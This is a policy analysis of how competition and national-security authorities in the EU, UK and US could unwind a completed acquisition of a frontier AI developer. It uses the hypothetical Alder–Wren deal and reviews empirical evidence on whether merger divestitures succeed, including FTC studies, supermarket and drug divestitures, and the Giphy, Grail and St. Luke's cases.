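The European Commission has strong powers over a narrower set of deals. According to the 2020 *Antitrust* article, it can challenge only transactions that companies must notify. Under the main test, companies must notify a deal if their combined worldwide sales exceed €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in EU sales. They may not close the deal until the Commission approves it. If they close without approval or after a prohibition, the Commission can order them to dissolve the merger. Approval is far more final than in the United States, and the Commission can revoke it only for reasons such as false information or a broken commitment.

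Turnover is a poor guide to an AI start-up's importance, because the start-up may have a frontier model but hardly any European customers. The Commission tried to fill this gap by inviting national authorities to refer small but important deals to it, even when those authorities had no power to review the deals themselves. It used this route to challenge the purchase of Grail, a cancer-test developer with no sales in Europe, by Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a country cannot refer a deal that its own law does not let it examine. The Commission then withdrew its orders, but Illumina had already divested Grail.

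The Illumina ruling affected an AI deal within weeks. Earlier that year, Microsoft had hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and licensed its models. The Commission considered this a merger in substance, but seven countries withdrew their requests for a review after the ruling, and the Commission dropped the matter.

Some national authorities have since become more important because they can call in deals that fall below the usual notification thresholds. Italy's authority can do this for up to six months after closing. In 2024 it called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software shares out work among AI chips, and referred it to the Commission. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court. The Court of Justice also held in the 2023 Towercast case that national authorities can treat an unreviewed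 purchase by an already dominant company as an abuse of dominance.

Britain's system is the most directly suited to stopping integration after closing. Companies do not have to notify a merger, so the CMA often starts work on deals that are already complete. It can review a deal if the target has more than £100 million in UK turnover, or if the merger creates or increases a share of at least 25 per cent in the supply of some product. Since January 2025 it can also review a purchase by a company that already has a 33 per cent share and £350 million in UK turnover, if the target has some connection with Britain. This last test can cover the purchase of a young rival that sells little or does not overlap with the buyer.

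The CMA can impose a hold-separate order without the company's consent or a judge's approval, and can order a company to reverse integration that has already happened. It fined Meta £50.5 million for breaching a hold-separate order during its review of Meta's purchase of Giphy, a library of animated images that Meta later had to sell. The definition of a merger is also flexible. In 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as one because a team and its know-how can be a business, though it found no likely harm to competition.

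The CMA has only four months to open an in-depth investigation, counted from when the deal closes or when its main facts become public, whichever is later. After that, it can no longer use its merger powers against the deal, whatever Alder goes on to do with Wren.

### National security review

Governments also examine takeovers for national security, under separate laws with different tests. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, made up of government departments, can review a completed purchase that nobody reported to it, and the president can order the buyer to sell. These powers apply only to foreign buyers, so the committee has no role if Alder and Wren are both American-owned.

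Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 has no such limit. Buyers must notify the government of many acquisitions in 17 sensitive fields, including AI, and a deal that closes without the required approval is void. For deals outside the compulsory system, ministers can intervene up to five years after closing if they act within six months of learning of the deal. In November 2022 they ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell most of a Welsh factory it had taken over in July 2021. Neither government had to prove that prices would rise or that rivals would disappear, and courts usually defer to ministers on security.

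| Power | What the authority must show | When it can act after closing |
|---|---|---|
| US Clayton Act, section 7 | The deal may substantially lessen competition | No limitation period for federal agencies |
| US Sherman Act, section 2 | Monopoly power, won or kept by anticompetitive means | No limitation period for federal agencies, but on the Meta ruling the FTC must prove present monopoly power in court |
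| EU merger rules | The deal would significantly impede effective competition | If the companies closed without approval, or a country validly referred the deal |
| EU dominance rules | The buyer was already dominant and the purchase was an abuse | Where no authority reviewed the deal under merger rules |
| UK merger rules | The deal has substantially lessened competition, or probably will | Four months to open an in-depth investigation |
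| UK security review | A risk to national security | Up to five years, or without that limit if the buyer failed to make a compulsory filing |
| US foreign investment review | A foreign buyer and a threat to national security | Years later, unless the committee has already approved the deal |

### Does a loss of safety count as a loss of competition?

None of the competition tests refers to safety. To undo Alder's purchase on the grounds that it weakened safety work, an authority would have to show that less rivalry led to less safety for the public. It could make that argument because competition law recognises harms other than higher prices, including worse quality and less innovation.

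An authority could also argue that the merger reduced quality. When Wren was independent, a bank worried about leaks could move its business there, so Alder tested its models thoroughly to keep the bank. After the merger, the bank has fewer alternatives, so Alder cuts its testing and the bank pays the same price for a worse product. To prove this, the authority would want internal documents in which Alder's managers worried about losing customers to a safer rival, and evidence that the merger caused the cuts.

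The FTC made a similar argument about Facebook and Instagram, which are free. It said that Meta had in effect raised its price by making the apps worse, mainly by showing more advertisements. In its post-trial brief, the FTC (2025) objected to any demand for a "net" quality score and pointed to internal comparisons that ranked Meta among the worst companies in the country. Boasberg was not persuaded, writing that advertisements were only one part of quality and that Meta had added scores of features and made the advertisements more relevant. If other judges reason as he did, Alder could halve its testing and still have a good defence, because its new model could write better software and answer more questions, and most customers would prefer it.

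Harm to innovation may be a better argument. When the chemical companies Dow and DuPont merged in 2017, the European Commission found that they would have less reason to develop new pesticides. It approved the deal only on condition that DuPont sell much of its pesticide business, including most of its global research organisation. An authority could argue that Alder and Wren ran two of the few serious programmes for making frontier models reliable, and that the merged company would close one. Here too it would have to show that the programmes competed. If Wren's testers published everything and Alder's managers never saw them as a threat, closing the team might seriously harm safety without reducing competition.

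Neither argument covers catastrophic harm to people who are not Alder's customers, or the loss of a second group of experts who can disagree in public. An authority could describe these harms in its decision, but a court would probably not accept them as the reason for a breakup.

British ministers can intervene in newspaper mergers to protect the plurality of the media, separately from the CMA's competition test, because Parliament decided that these mergers can damage public debate even when readers and advertisers still have plenty of choice. Ministers can add similar grounds for intervention with Parliament's approval, as they did in 2020 for the ability to respond to public health emergencies. The safety of AI systems is not one of these grounds. If ministers added it, they could act on the loss of Wren's testers without having to prove that Alder's customers were worse off.

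## How often do divestitures work when they are agreed before a merger closes?

Most divestitures in merger cases are conditions of approval. The companies agree to sell the part of the business that worries the authority, and they can close the rest of the deal. If the FTC had examined Alder's purchase of Wren in advance, for example, it might have allowed the deal on condition that Alder sold Wren's coding assistant.

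A divestiture is most likely to work if it is agreed before the merger closes, because the companies have not begun to integrate and the authority can reject an inadequate package of assets or a weak buyer while they are still eager to close. Even so, about a quarter of the sales in the FTC's first study of its remedies failed, as did about a sixth of the cases in its second. Later research on supermarkets and drugs, which used stricter measures of success, found worse results.

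### The FTC's two studies

*A Study of the Commission's Divestiture Process* (Davidson and Licker, 1999) covers 35 FTC orders from 1990 to 1994, under which 50 buyers acquired businesses or assets. FTC staff interviewed 37 of the buyers and counted a sale as a success if the buyer started operating in the relevant market reasonably quickly and could compete there. They did not assess how competition in the market as a whole had changed.

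On this test, 28 of the 37 sales succeeded, or about 75 per cent. The rate for all 50 could be anywhere from 56 to 82 per cent, depending on how the other 13 buyers fared. Buying a business is risky even when no regulator is involved. Davidson and Licker cite earlier research in which buyers regarded roughly a third of voluntary acquisitions as failures.

Sales of an ongoing business succeeded in 19 out of 22 cases, compared with 9 out of 15 for sales of selected assets such as patents, know-how, brand names or pieces of equipment. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in 13. Most of the 22 businesses had never run as separate companies, but the study still counted them as ongoing because a buyer could start selling to the same customers the next day.

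Nineteen of the 37 buyers still depended on the seller for something after the sale, usually supplies or technical help. This dependence crippled six of them and harmed another seven, but the remaining six could not have succeeded without it. A buyer of selected assets often has to get whatever the sale left out from the company it is supposed to compete with.

After 1999, the FTC more often insisted on an "upfront buyer", meaning one that it approves before it accepts the settlement. It also cut the time allowed for other sales to six months and appointed more independent monitors. In 2017 it published a second study, covering all 89 of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012. Staff examined 50 of these as case studies. According to the FTC's summary, they interviewed nearly 200 businesses for the case studies and collected sales data from almost as many.

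The FTC set a harder test for these 50 orders. An order succeeded only if competition stayed at its old level or returned to it within two to three years. If the return took longer, the FTC recorded a "qualified success". Of the 50 orders, 69 per cent succeeded and 14 per cent were qualified successes. A few of the orders concerned mergers that had already closed.

Every buyer of an ongoing business succeeded. Buyers of selected assets did worse, and some failed even though the FTC had approved them upfront. Several had trouble with back-office work such as accounting and information technology, which was more complicated than the FTC, the buyers or the sellers had expected. Some also said they had too little time, or too little access to staff and premises, to find out what they were buying.

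### What counted as success

The FTC judged the other 39 orders in the 2017 study by easier tests. *Paul Weiss Discusses an FTC Study on Merger Remedies* (2017), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives the results for 15 orders on supermarkets, pharmacies, funeral homes and clinics. For these, the FTC sent questionnaires and checked whether the divested business was still in the market. The remaining 24 orders were all on pharmaceuticals. A divestiture of a drug already on sale passed if the new owner kept selling it. For a "pipeline" drug, one still in development, the seller only had to hand over the assets.

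| Sales examined | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 37 sales, 1990–94 | The buyer could operate and compete in the market | 28 of 37 |
| 50 orders, 2006–12 | Competition stayed at or returned to its old level | 69%, plus 14% that took longer |
| 43 shops, clinics and similar businesses, 2006–12 | The business was still in the market | 39 of 43 |
| 60 drugs already on sale, 2006–12 | The buyer sold the drug | About 75% |
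| 32 pipeline drugs, 2006–12 | The seller transferred the assets | 32 of 32 |

The economist John Kwoka criticized these shifting definitions as soon as the study appeared. *Pharmaceutical Mergers* (Feldman, Schor and colleagues, 2026) quotes his complaint that the pipeline test "does not even purport to measure survivorship of the assets", let alone their effect on competition. It also quotes the law professor Chris Sagers, who pointed out that the FTC would never let a defendant prove that a market was competitive by showing that none of its competitors had gone bankrupt. Kwoka's *Revisiting Structural Remedies* finds weak methods and inconsistent standards in several widely cited studies and concludes that divestitures should be used much more narrowly than they have been.

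Kwoka's own evidence is also disputed. In a 2014 book, he reported that prices rose by about 7 per cent on average after mergers that the agencies had approved with divestitures. Michael Vita, an FTC economist, and his colleague F. David Osinski argued that the book's data could not support its conclusions about remedies, and the two sides exchanged replies for several years.

Kwoka is right about the pipeline drugs, because the FTC checked only whether those remedies took place, so they could not fail. His criticism is weaker for the 50 case studies, in which the FTC examined whether competition had recovered, partly using sales figures. But FTC staff were judging remedies that their own agency had designed, and they relied heavily on interviews.

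The European Commission's competition department also reviewed its own work in its 2005 *Merger Remedies Study*, which covered 96 remedies, mostly divestitures, from 40 decisions made between 1996 and 2000. The department rated 57 per cent of the remedies it could analyse as effective, 24 per cent as partially effective and 7 per cent as ineffective, and could not classify the rest. The most common serious flaw was a package that left out something the business needed. If partial successes count, the European and American success rates are both a little over 80 per cent, but the European officials rated more of their cases as partial successes.

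### What happened to 448 supermarkets

*Antitrust on Aisle Five* (Dong, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tracks divested supermarkets directly instead of relying on interviews. Since 1990 the FTC has required supermarket chains to sell more than 600 stores as a condition of merging. The researchers, several of whom work at the FTC, matched 448 stores from a list of 601 to official quarterly records of employment and payroll at every American workplace.

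The researchers estimated what would have happened without a sale by comparing each store with the ten nearest similar stores. Each comparison store belonged to a chain, was within two years of the same age and had a similar number of employees. It was also outside the local area, so that the sale could not have affected it, and had no connection with the merging companies. The researchers measured all changes from a year before the sale, in case the owner had started to neglect a store it expected to lose.

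Within five years, 33 per cent of the divested stores had closed, compared with 14 per cent of the other stores. On average over the five years, a divested store was 17 percentage points more likely to have closed. The stores that stayed open had about 15 per cent fewer employees than they would otherwise have had. Counting both the closures and the smaller staffs, divesting the stores reduced employment by 31 per cent.

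Some of the surviving stores had gone back to the companies that sold them, so they no longer competed with those companies. If these stores count as failures, the gap in survival after five years grows from 20 to 27 percentage points.

These results are not especially bad by the standard of the 1999 study, since two-thirds of the stores were still trading after five years. Much of the apparent conflict between the FTC's optimism and the supermarket figures comes from measuring whether a store is open rather than how much business it does. FTC records for two mergers show that sales at the divested stores fell by 20 to 30 per cent, and at the stores from one of those mergers, profit margins fell by more than 80 per cent.

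The FTC's reforms after 1999 do not seem to have helped. Over five years, employment fell by an average of 28 per cent at stores sold before 2008 and by 35 per cent at those sold later, even though upfront buyers had become standard by then. The later stores also closed much sooner. After one year, their survival rate was 31 percentage points below the comparison group's, compared with a gap of 3 points for the earlier stores. The mergers and economic conditions differed between the two periods, so the reforms may have prevented something worse.

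Employment is an imperfect measure of competition. A more efficient owner might run a store with fewer people, although it would not normally lose a quarter of its sales as well. The comparison stores matched the divested ones in size and age but not in profitability, so some of the closures might have happened under any owner. In the earlier period, employment at the divested stores had been falling for years before the sale.

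Dong and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of Yelp reviews by Hosken, Pinter and Raval, who found that customers left more negative reviews, especially about prices, after two large supermarket divestitures.

### Why the stores did badly

Dong and colleagues used confidential records that the FTC had collected from supermarket chains to test three explanations. They found support for two, weak stores and weak buyers, but little for the third, the cost of changing owners.

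In the two mergers for which stores could be compared, the companies had sold their weaker ones. In one merger, the divested stores had 17 per cent lower sales and 44 per cent lower profit margins than stores the companies kept within ten miles. In the other, the divested stores' sales were 62 per cent lower and their margins 90 per cent lower, so they were barely breaking even before the sale.

The buyers also tended to be weaker operators than the sellers. In one merger, the buyer's existing stores sold 15 per cent less than the seller's, though they were much more profitable. In another, the buyer's existing stores sold 58 per cent less. In a third merger, where several chains bought stores, sales were about a third lower in the long run at stores that went to smaller chains, but rose by 10 to 15 per cent at stores that went to chains with at least 500 outlets. The large chains may have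 picked better stores, so their skill may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers estimated how a change of owner affects sales by looking at three voluntary purchases unrelated to a merger remedy. Sales fell by about 2 per cent in two of them and 8 per cent in the third, far less than after a divestiture. Refitting a divested store cost between 4 and 8 per cent of a year's sales on average, too little to explain a lasting decline. But the stores in the voluntary purchases kept their old names, whereas divested stores usually have to change theirs. Divested stores may therefore have lost some sales because shoppers were loyal to the old chain, which neither test would detect.

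Buyers also differed in how well they planned. One buyer of divested stores assumed sales would hold steady or grow slightly, but after two years they were 8.5 per cent below its forecast. In a separate acquisition, a larger and more experienced chain expected sales to start more than 12 per cent below their normal level and to take seven to ten years to recover.

A divestiture can fail when a small chain buys too many stores. In 2015 the FTC let Albertsons merge with Safeway on the condition that they sell 168 supermarkets. Haggen, a chain with 18 stores, bought 146 of them and filed for bankruptcy that same year, and Albertsons bought back some of the stores. Kroger later tried to buy Albertsons and offered to sell 579 stores to C&S, which was mainly a wholesaler. A federal judge blocked the merger in December 2024, partly because she doubted that C&S could compete.

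### Why a seller chooses badly

An ordinary seller takes the highest bid, which usually comes from the buyer who can do the most with the business, but a seller that will have to compete with the buyer may do better to refuse that bid.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Wren's coding assistant would earn $2 billion a year for a strong buyer and $1 billion a year for a weak one. Counting five years of earnings, the strong buyer could afford to pay up to $5 billion more. But the strong buyer would also win customers from Alder and force Alder to cut prices for those who stayed. If this cost Alder $1.5 billion a year more than competition from the weak buyer would, Alder would lose an extra $7.5 billion over the same five years. Alder would therefore be at least $2.5 billion better off accepting the weak buyer's lower offer.

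The strong buyer cannot solve this by bidding more, because part of what Alder loses goes to customers as lower prices, so the buyer never receives it and cannot offer it to Alder. The same reasoning applies to the choice of assets. Alder would have less reason to choose badly if the strong buyer were likely to win customers mainly from other companies.

Buyers in the 1999 study gave examples of this behaviour. One company bought the rights to three products and wanted a fourth to complete its range, but the seller refused because the order did not require it. The seller had to provide technical help, but it sent an employee who had never worked with the equipment. A start-up that relied on the seller for supplies got nothing for a long period because the seller's production line had broken down. The start-up later suspected the breakdown was deliberate. Two makers of consumer goods said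 the seller had timed the release of a similar product to disrupt their launches.

A buyer whose business has failed has a motive to blame the seller, and Davidson and Licker found no conclusive evidence that any seller had broken its order. But a seller can hurt a buyer without breaking its order, because an order cannot list all the help a new owner will need. In a normal licensing deal, the seller has a reason to give that help because it earns royalties when the buyer does well. A divestiture deliberately cuts such ties.

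Many buyers did not protect themselves by haggling, although FTC staff had expected them to, because they thought they were getting a bargain and feared losing it to another buyer if they complained. Even large multinational companies misunderstood the businesses they were buying. A buyer can also profit from a purchase that does nothing for competition, as one did in the 1980s by scrapping the assets and reselling them.

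### Drugs, where the product may not exist yet

Generic drugs should be easier to transfer than supermarkets, because the product is a known chemical and doesn't depend on a location. In a 2022 paper, Chen, Garmon, Rios and Schmidt studied the generic drugs that the FTC ordered companies to sell after mergers between 2005 and 2016. According to Dong and colleagues' summary of the paper, the affected markets had fewer competitors than comparable markets two to four years later, because more firms left and fewer entered. Chen and co-authors estimated that prices rose by 2 to 6 per cent, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no increase.

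Pipeline drugs did much worse. Feldman and colleagues followed 75 of them from 26 mergers between 2006 and 2018 and counted a divestiture as a success if the drug won more than 1 per cent of the market for its active ingredient. Only 14 drugs met that standard. Of the other 61, 29 never received regulatory approval, 18 were approved but later left the market for reasons other than safety or effectiveness, and 14 were still on the market with tiny shares. The FTC's 2017 study, which covers part of the same period, had counted every pipeline divestiture as a success.

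The 81 per cent failure rate has no comparison group. Many drugs also fail under their original owners, so these figures don't show how many of the 61 would have reached patients without the merger. And 70 of the 75 were generics, some of which may have been entering markets that already had several sellers. The FTC nevertheless lost confidence in some of these sales. In February 2018 Bruce Hoffman, who ran its competition bureau, reportedly called the failure rate for complex products such as inhalers and injectable drugs "startlingly high". He said the FTC would in future want companies to sell the version they were already manufacturing.

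Two years later the FTC accepted another pipeline sale when AbbVie bought Allergan. Allergan returned brazikumab, an experimental drug for bowel disease, to AstraZeneca, which had licensed it to Allergan. AstraZeneca paid nothing for it and kept the $250 million that Allergan had paid for the licence. Rohit Chopra, a commissioner who voted against the settlement, said AstraZeneca had acquired an option to compete but had not committed to doing so. The majority replied that AstraZeneca's incentive to develop the drug depended on what it could earn from it, not on what it had paid. AstraZeneca stopped developing the drug for bowel disease in 2023.

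### Where divestitures worked

Most studies of a single divestiture have found that it preserved competition. *Defining Remedy Success* (Osinski, 2020) cites three such studies, on casinos, Swedish beer and the non-prescription medicines that Johnson & Johnson sold when it bought Pfizer's consumer health business. A 2021 study by Argentesi and colleagues also found that a supermarket divestiture in the Netherlands had succeeded, so even grocery divestitures can work.

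Unlike Dong and colleagues, these researchers often studied prices or product variety across the market, which can hold up even if the divested business struggles, as long as other competitors remain. The fate of the divested business matters more in frontier AI, because there are only about five developers and few others could make up for its failure.

In the successful sales, the buyer took over a business that was already earning money, and needed the seller's help only briefly. A beer or medicine brand already has customers when it is sold, and a company that makes similar products can add it to its own factories and delivery routes. A casino comes with its building, staff and gamblers. The FTC's 2017 study also found that buyers of selected assets did best when they already ran similar operations and knew the market and its customers.

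The evidence on the buyer's size is less consistent. In the 1999 study, smaller companies did at least as well as large ones, with 3 clear failures among 23 buyers compared with 4 among 14. In the supermarket merger with several buyers, the small chains did far worse. This may be because size matters in businesses that depend on bulk buying and a large distribution network, while elsewhere a small owner's commitment can make up for a lack of scale. A frontier AI developer needs billions of dollars' worth of computing power, so in this respect it is much closer to a supermarket chain.

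Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has adopted most of these lessons. He ordinarily wants the sale of a standalone business or something very close to it, with as few continuing ties to the seller as possible and a buyer with the resources and experience to compete.

Wren's coding assistant might fail that test even before integration. It has customers and revenue, but it runs on a model that Wren also uses for its other products. The customers will leave if the buyer cannot produce a better model within months. That model is more like a pipeline drug than a beer brand, since it may never work well enough to sell.

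Feldman and colleagues propose two ways to shift this risk onto the seller. The merging companies could sell the product already on the market and keep the unfinished one. Or they could sell the unfinished product, but if it had not won a significant market share by a set date, they would have to take it back and give up the established one. Under the second rule, Alder would have to sell its own coding assistant if the buyer of Wren's assistant failed. Alder would then have a strong reason to choose a capable buyer and to send engineers who knew the system.

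## How often does a remedy work after a merger has closed?

Alder has to satisfy the authority before it can acquire Wren, but once the deal has closed, it usually gains from delay. Remedies seem to work less well at this stage, though the evidence is thin. In the largest modern collection of American cases, 44 per cent ended with the divested assets leaving the market within two to four years. An older study, which used a stricter test, found about three-quarters of remedies deficient or worse.

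Integration, the most obvious explanation, does not account for every result. Some businesses that the acquirer never absorbed also did badly, and one that the acquirer had owned for twelve years was sold and kept running.

### The 48 American cases

Kwoka and Valletti collected all 48 actions that the US agencies took against completed mergers between 2001 and 2023. Only two ended with a purely structural remedy. Most combined a structural remedy with conduct rules. In others the agencies relied on conduct rules alone, which they did more often when they had waited longer to act.

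The economists do not state in their summary how many cases the 44 per cent is a share of. If it were all 48, the assets would have disappeared in 21. But a case that ended with conduct rules alone has no divested assets to track, so it should not count. "Most" of the 48 means at least 25, and two more were purely structural, so at least 27 cases should have involved a divestiture. The number of failures is therefore between 12 and 21, and a single case changes the rate by two to four percentage points. Kwoka and Valletti put survival at "barely half of cases" in their abstract, slightly below the 56 per cent implied by the 44 per cent failure rate.

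Divested assets were more likely to survive if the agency acted soon after the merger, if the companies had notified the deal in advance, and if the assets went to an independent third party rather than the original owner or a start-up. All three factors plausibly helped, but these correlations don't prove that they did. Advance filing applies only to larger deals, so the notified businesses were probably sturdier to begin with. Agencies may also act fastest where the harm is plain and the acquired business is still easy to identify. A few dozen cases are too few to separate these influences reliably.

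The finding about buyers makes it harder to choose a buyer for an AI developer. Returning Wren to its founders would be the most natural way to unwind Alder's purchase, but Wren would then be a start-up under its original owners, the kind of buyer that did worse in these cases. A large technology company could afford to train Wren's next model, but it may already own a frontier developer or a stake in one. Selling Wren to such a company would reduce Alder's market share without adding an independent developer.

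### From survival to competition

The survival rate is an upper limit on how often these divestitures restored competition, since some survivors may compete weakly. For example, if 56 per cent of divested businesses survive and 70 per cent of the survivors compete as strongly as they did before the merger, the success rate is 0.56 × 0.70, or about 39 per cent. The 70 per cent is an assumption that no study supports. If it were 50 per cent, the success rate would be 28 per cent, and if it were 90 per cent, about 50 per cent.

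The limit applies to what the divested business itself contributes. A market can recover without that business if new companies enter, as supermarkets might in a growing town. Entry is less likely where it costs billions of dollars a year.

### What older studies found

Before companies had to report mergers in advance, American agencies often had to undo them after they closed. Elzinga (1967), in *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases*, studied how well they did this. He started with the 81 cases the government had filed by the end of 1960 under the merger law as strengthened in 1950. He excluded cases the government had lost, abandoned or not yet finished by the end of 1964, cases about banks, utilities and cooperatives, and cases with too little information. He judged the remaining 39 mainly from the agencies' own files.

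Elzinga graded each remedy by whether it had produced an independent and viable business. A "successful" remedy put the business under an owner with no other interests in the industry, or stopped the merger before it did any harm. A "sufficient" one fell slightly short, for instance because the buyer was a small competitor or a very large conglomerate. A "deficient" one had one serious flaw, such as the sale of only part of what the company had bought. "Unsuccessful" remedies included token sales, sales to a major competitor, and orders that restricted the merged company's conduct without breaking it up.

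He rated 6 remedies successful, 4 sufficient, 8 deficient and 21 unsuccessful. In the cases with financial data, the government challenged acquisitions worth $1.13 billion and got firms to divest $328 million in assets, or 29 per cent of that value.

Elzinga then adjusted for delay, moving a remedy down one category if it had taken at least three years from the acquisition and two categories if it had taken five. Only four cases stayed in the top two categories. In three of them, the government had stopped the deal before it was fully completed, so there was nothing to divest. The fourth was a purchase of shares. By this test, the government got no good results in cases where one company had already bought and taken over another's assets.

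Those three early interventions also make the results in his first ranking look better. Of the other 36 remedies, 7 were at least sufficient, or about a fifth.

When the government obtained a divestiture, it came on average 66 months after the acquisition. The FTC typically filed its complaint after 19 months and the Justice Department after about 11, so roughly four years of the delay came after the agency sued.

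These ratings measure the orders more than competition. Elzinga wanted to track the restored companies' profits, but the orders seldom produced a truly independent company whose accounts he could follow. He could mark down a thriving business because its new owner was a conglomerate. In many of the cases he rated as failures, nobody had seriously attempted a full divestiture. He blamed judges who thought breakups too harsh and government lawyers who worked hard to prove a violation but gave little thought to the remedy. An order that only bans future acquisitions does nothing to unwind a merger, so its failure is weak evidence about whether unwinding is possible.

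Later researchers reached similar conclusions. Pfunder, Plaine and Whittemore wrote in 1972 about cases from the 1950s and 1960s, and Robert Rogowsky wrote in the 1980s about cases from the 1970s. They found that remedies had failed in a great majority of cases. Recurring faults included partial divestitures and reliance on conduct orders.

When the FTC (2017) announced the results of its second study of its own remedies, it gave no separate success rate for completed mergers, which would have allowed a modern comparison. Every divestiture of an ongoing business in that study succeeded, but this is a poor guide to completed mergers because there may be no ongoing business left to sell after integration.

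### Why the cases take so long

In *Consummated Merger Challenges*, a 2012 speech to lawyers, then FTC commissioner J. Thomas Rosch said companies complained that the agency's investigations of completed deals took too long, and he largely agreed with them.

An investigation of a completed deal has no deadline, unlike a review before closing. Staff have good reason to keep looking for evidence that might surprise them later, a single commissioner can delay the vote, and the company often has nothing to gain from a quick decision. Rosch had no data, but he thought these investigations might take twice as long on average as reviews before closing.

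Companies are also more likely to litigate when a merger has already closed. Of the nine completed mergers that the FTC challenged between March 2009 and March 2012, four led to litigation, compared with six of 39 that had not yet closed. Rosch attributed this to companies having more to lose when they would have to pay to take a merged business apart.

A long case can damage the acquired business even if its owner leaves it alone. Rosch warned that customers, suppliers and employees may go elsewhere because they expect a breakup. Wren's researchers would receive offers from other developers throughout the lawsuit, and many would not wait three years to learn who would employ them.

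Charles River Associates' *Breaking up mergers after the fact* (2023), a summary of an article, warns that companies that fear a breakup may integrate more than efficiency requires to make a later divestiture harder. They may also disguise the merger's harmful effects while the authority is watching. Alder could integrate more than it needs to by moving Wren's staff onto joint projects, and an outsider would find this hard to distinguish from ordinary management.

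Rosch suggested a voluntary agreement. The FTC would promise a decision by a set date, such as six months after its first compulsory demand for evidence, and the company would supply its documents on schedule and pause integration until then. A company that wanted to make separation harder would presumably refuse.

### When there is little left to sell

Elzinga's case files include several businesses that had more or less ceased to exist by the time the government won. In 1955 *Farm Journal*, the leading American farming magazine, bought its main rival, *Country Gentleman*, but acquired little more than a list of subscribers and the right to offer them *Farm Journal* instead. Most of them accepted. When an FTC examiner ordered a divestiture about a year later, he admitted that the list was now worthless because the buyer had "extracted all the juice from that fruit". Something similar could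 happen with Wren's customers. Once they have rebuilt their software around Alder's model, a new owner of Wren would receive their names and contracts but might not win back their business.

The Erie Sand & Gravel Company bought a competitor that consisted mostly of three ships, some dock space and leases. By the time a court sent the case back to the FTC for further study, Erie had sold all three ships and they were in use elsewhere. The FTC dismissed the case as essentially moot.

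A different problem arose in a cement merger, where selling the acquired plant would not have restored a second producer. Diamond Alkali bought Bessemer Limestone in 1961 and closed its own cement plant the same year. Three years later an FTC examiner ordered it to sell the Bessemer plant, by then its only one. The sale would have given Bessemer a new owner but taken Diamond out of the cement business. The FTC's lawyers suggested letting Diamond keep the plant for up to three years while it built another.

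This could easily happen in AI. If Wren's model were better, Alder might stop training its own and move all its products to Wren's. An order to sell Wren would then leave Alder without a frontier model, and the number of developers would stay the same until Alder trained a new one.

Sometimes an authority finds a violation but decides that separating the firms would be too expensive and risky. The hospital group Evanston Northwestern bought Highland Park Hospital, near Chicago, in 2000, and the FTC challenged the deal in 2004. In 2007 the Commission found that the merger had raised prices illegally, but it overturned its own judge's order to sell the hospital. In the seven years since the merger, Highland Park had gained a heart surgery programme that might not attract enough patients on its own. It had also gained an electronic records system that would have been slow and expensive to replace,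 with some risk to patients during the change. The Commission instead ordered Evanston to set up a separate team to negotiate Highland Park's prices with insurers.

The Commission called the case highly unusual, and Rosch pointed out that the Commission had since gone back to ordering divestitures. In 2012 it ordered ProMedica to divest St. Luke's, an Ohio hospital. A hold-separate agreement had kept St. Luke's largely intact, and only its inpatient rehabilitation service had been combined with ProMedica's. The Commission said that unwinding any merger inevitably involves some cost, and that this was no reason to avoid doing it.

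Authorities can also order a company to rebuild what it has absorbed. After Chicago Bridge & Iron bought the relevant divisions of its main competitor in industrial storage tanks in 2001, the FTC ordered it to create a stand-alone division and sell it. An appeals court upheld the order seven years after the purchase. Creating a division that can build tanks is a large job, but the parent company knows in advance what the division needs. The remedy would be less certain in AI, because nobody could guarantee that a new laboratory would produce a frontier model.

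### Four businesses that did separate

Facebook, now Meta, bought Giphy in May 2020 for about $315 million, although early press reports put the price at $400 million. Giphy had a small advertising business that competed with Facebook's, and it ended with the merger. Britain's CMA imposed a hold-separate order within weeks and ordered a sale in November 2021. After an appeal and a second decision, Meta sold Giphy to the picture agency Shutterstock in June 2023 for $53 million, about a sixth of what it had paid. Meta also agreed to keep using Giphy's images, so Giphy still depended on its former owner as a customer.

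Giphy had told the CMA that its images were going out of fashion and that younger people found them embarrassing. It had a motive to understate its appeal, since it was arguing that only Meta would want to buy it. Even so, the market probably contributed at least as much to the fall in Giphy's price as anything Meta did to the business.

A low price can also mean that the seller preferred a weak buyer. American agencies usually see only the buyer that the companies have chosen. Wolters's *Courting Chaos in Market Competition* proposes requiring the companies to disclose every bid, so that an authority could check whether a stronger competitor had offered more.

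Illumina bought the cancer-test developer Grail in August 2021 for about $8 billion, while the European Commission was still reviewing the deal. It kept Grail separate from the start, first by its own promise and then under a Commission order. Both the Commission and the FTC told it to divest. In June 2024 Illumina made Grail independent again by distributing most of Grail's shares to Illumina's shareholders.

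Grail was making large losses and would soon have run out of money without outside funding. The Commission therefore required Illumina to give it nearly $1 billion, enough cash for about two and a half years. At first investors valued the whole company at roughly half that. Within two months Grail announced that it would cut about 30 per cent of its staff, but it went on selling its test. Grail is the closest of these businesses to an AI developer, because it had to spend heavily for years before its product could cover its costs. If Alder divested Wren without making a similar payment, Wren might last as an independent company only until the next training run.

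In 2012 Jeld-Wen bought a competitor and integrated it rather than holding it separate. The competitor's factory in Towanda, Pennsylvania, made the moulded panels that form the faces of interior doors. The Justice Department reviewed the deal and took no action. The merger left only two large American suppliers of the panels, and in 2016 a customer, Steves and Sons, sued. In 2018 a judge ordered Jeld-Wen to sell the factory, and an appeals court agreed in 2021. Jeld-Wen sold it in January 2025 for $115 million to Woodgrain, another maker of doors and mouldings.

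St. Luke's, an Ohio hospital, became independent of ProMedica in 2016, almost six years after joining it. In 2020 it joined another hospital group, McLaren, which closed it in 2023. St. Luke's would count as a success if the remedy were judged two to four years after the separation.

| Business | From closing to separation | Price recovered | Kept separate during the case | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
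| Giphy | 3 years 1 month | $53 million of about $315 million | Yes, from soon after closing | Continued under Shutterstock |
| Grail | 2 years 10 months | No sale; worth roughly $0.5 billion at first, after a purchase for about $8 billion | Yes, from closing | Cut staff, but continued as an independent company |
| Towanda factory | 12 years 3 months | $115 million | No | Sold to Woodgrain; too recent to judge |
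| St. Luke's | 5 years 10 months | No sale; became independent | Yes, from before closing | Joined another group in 2020, closed in 2023 |

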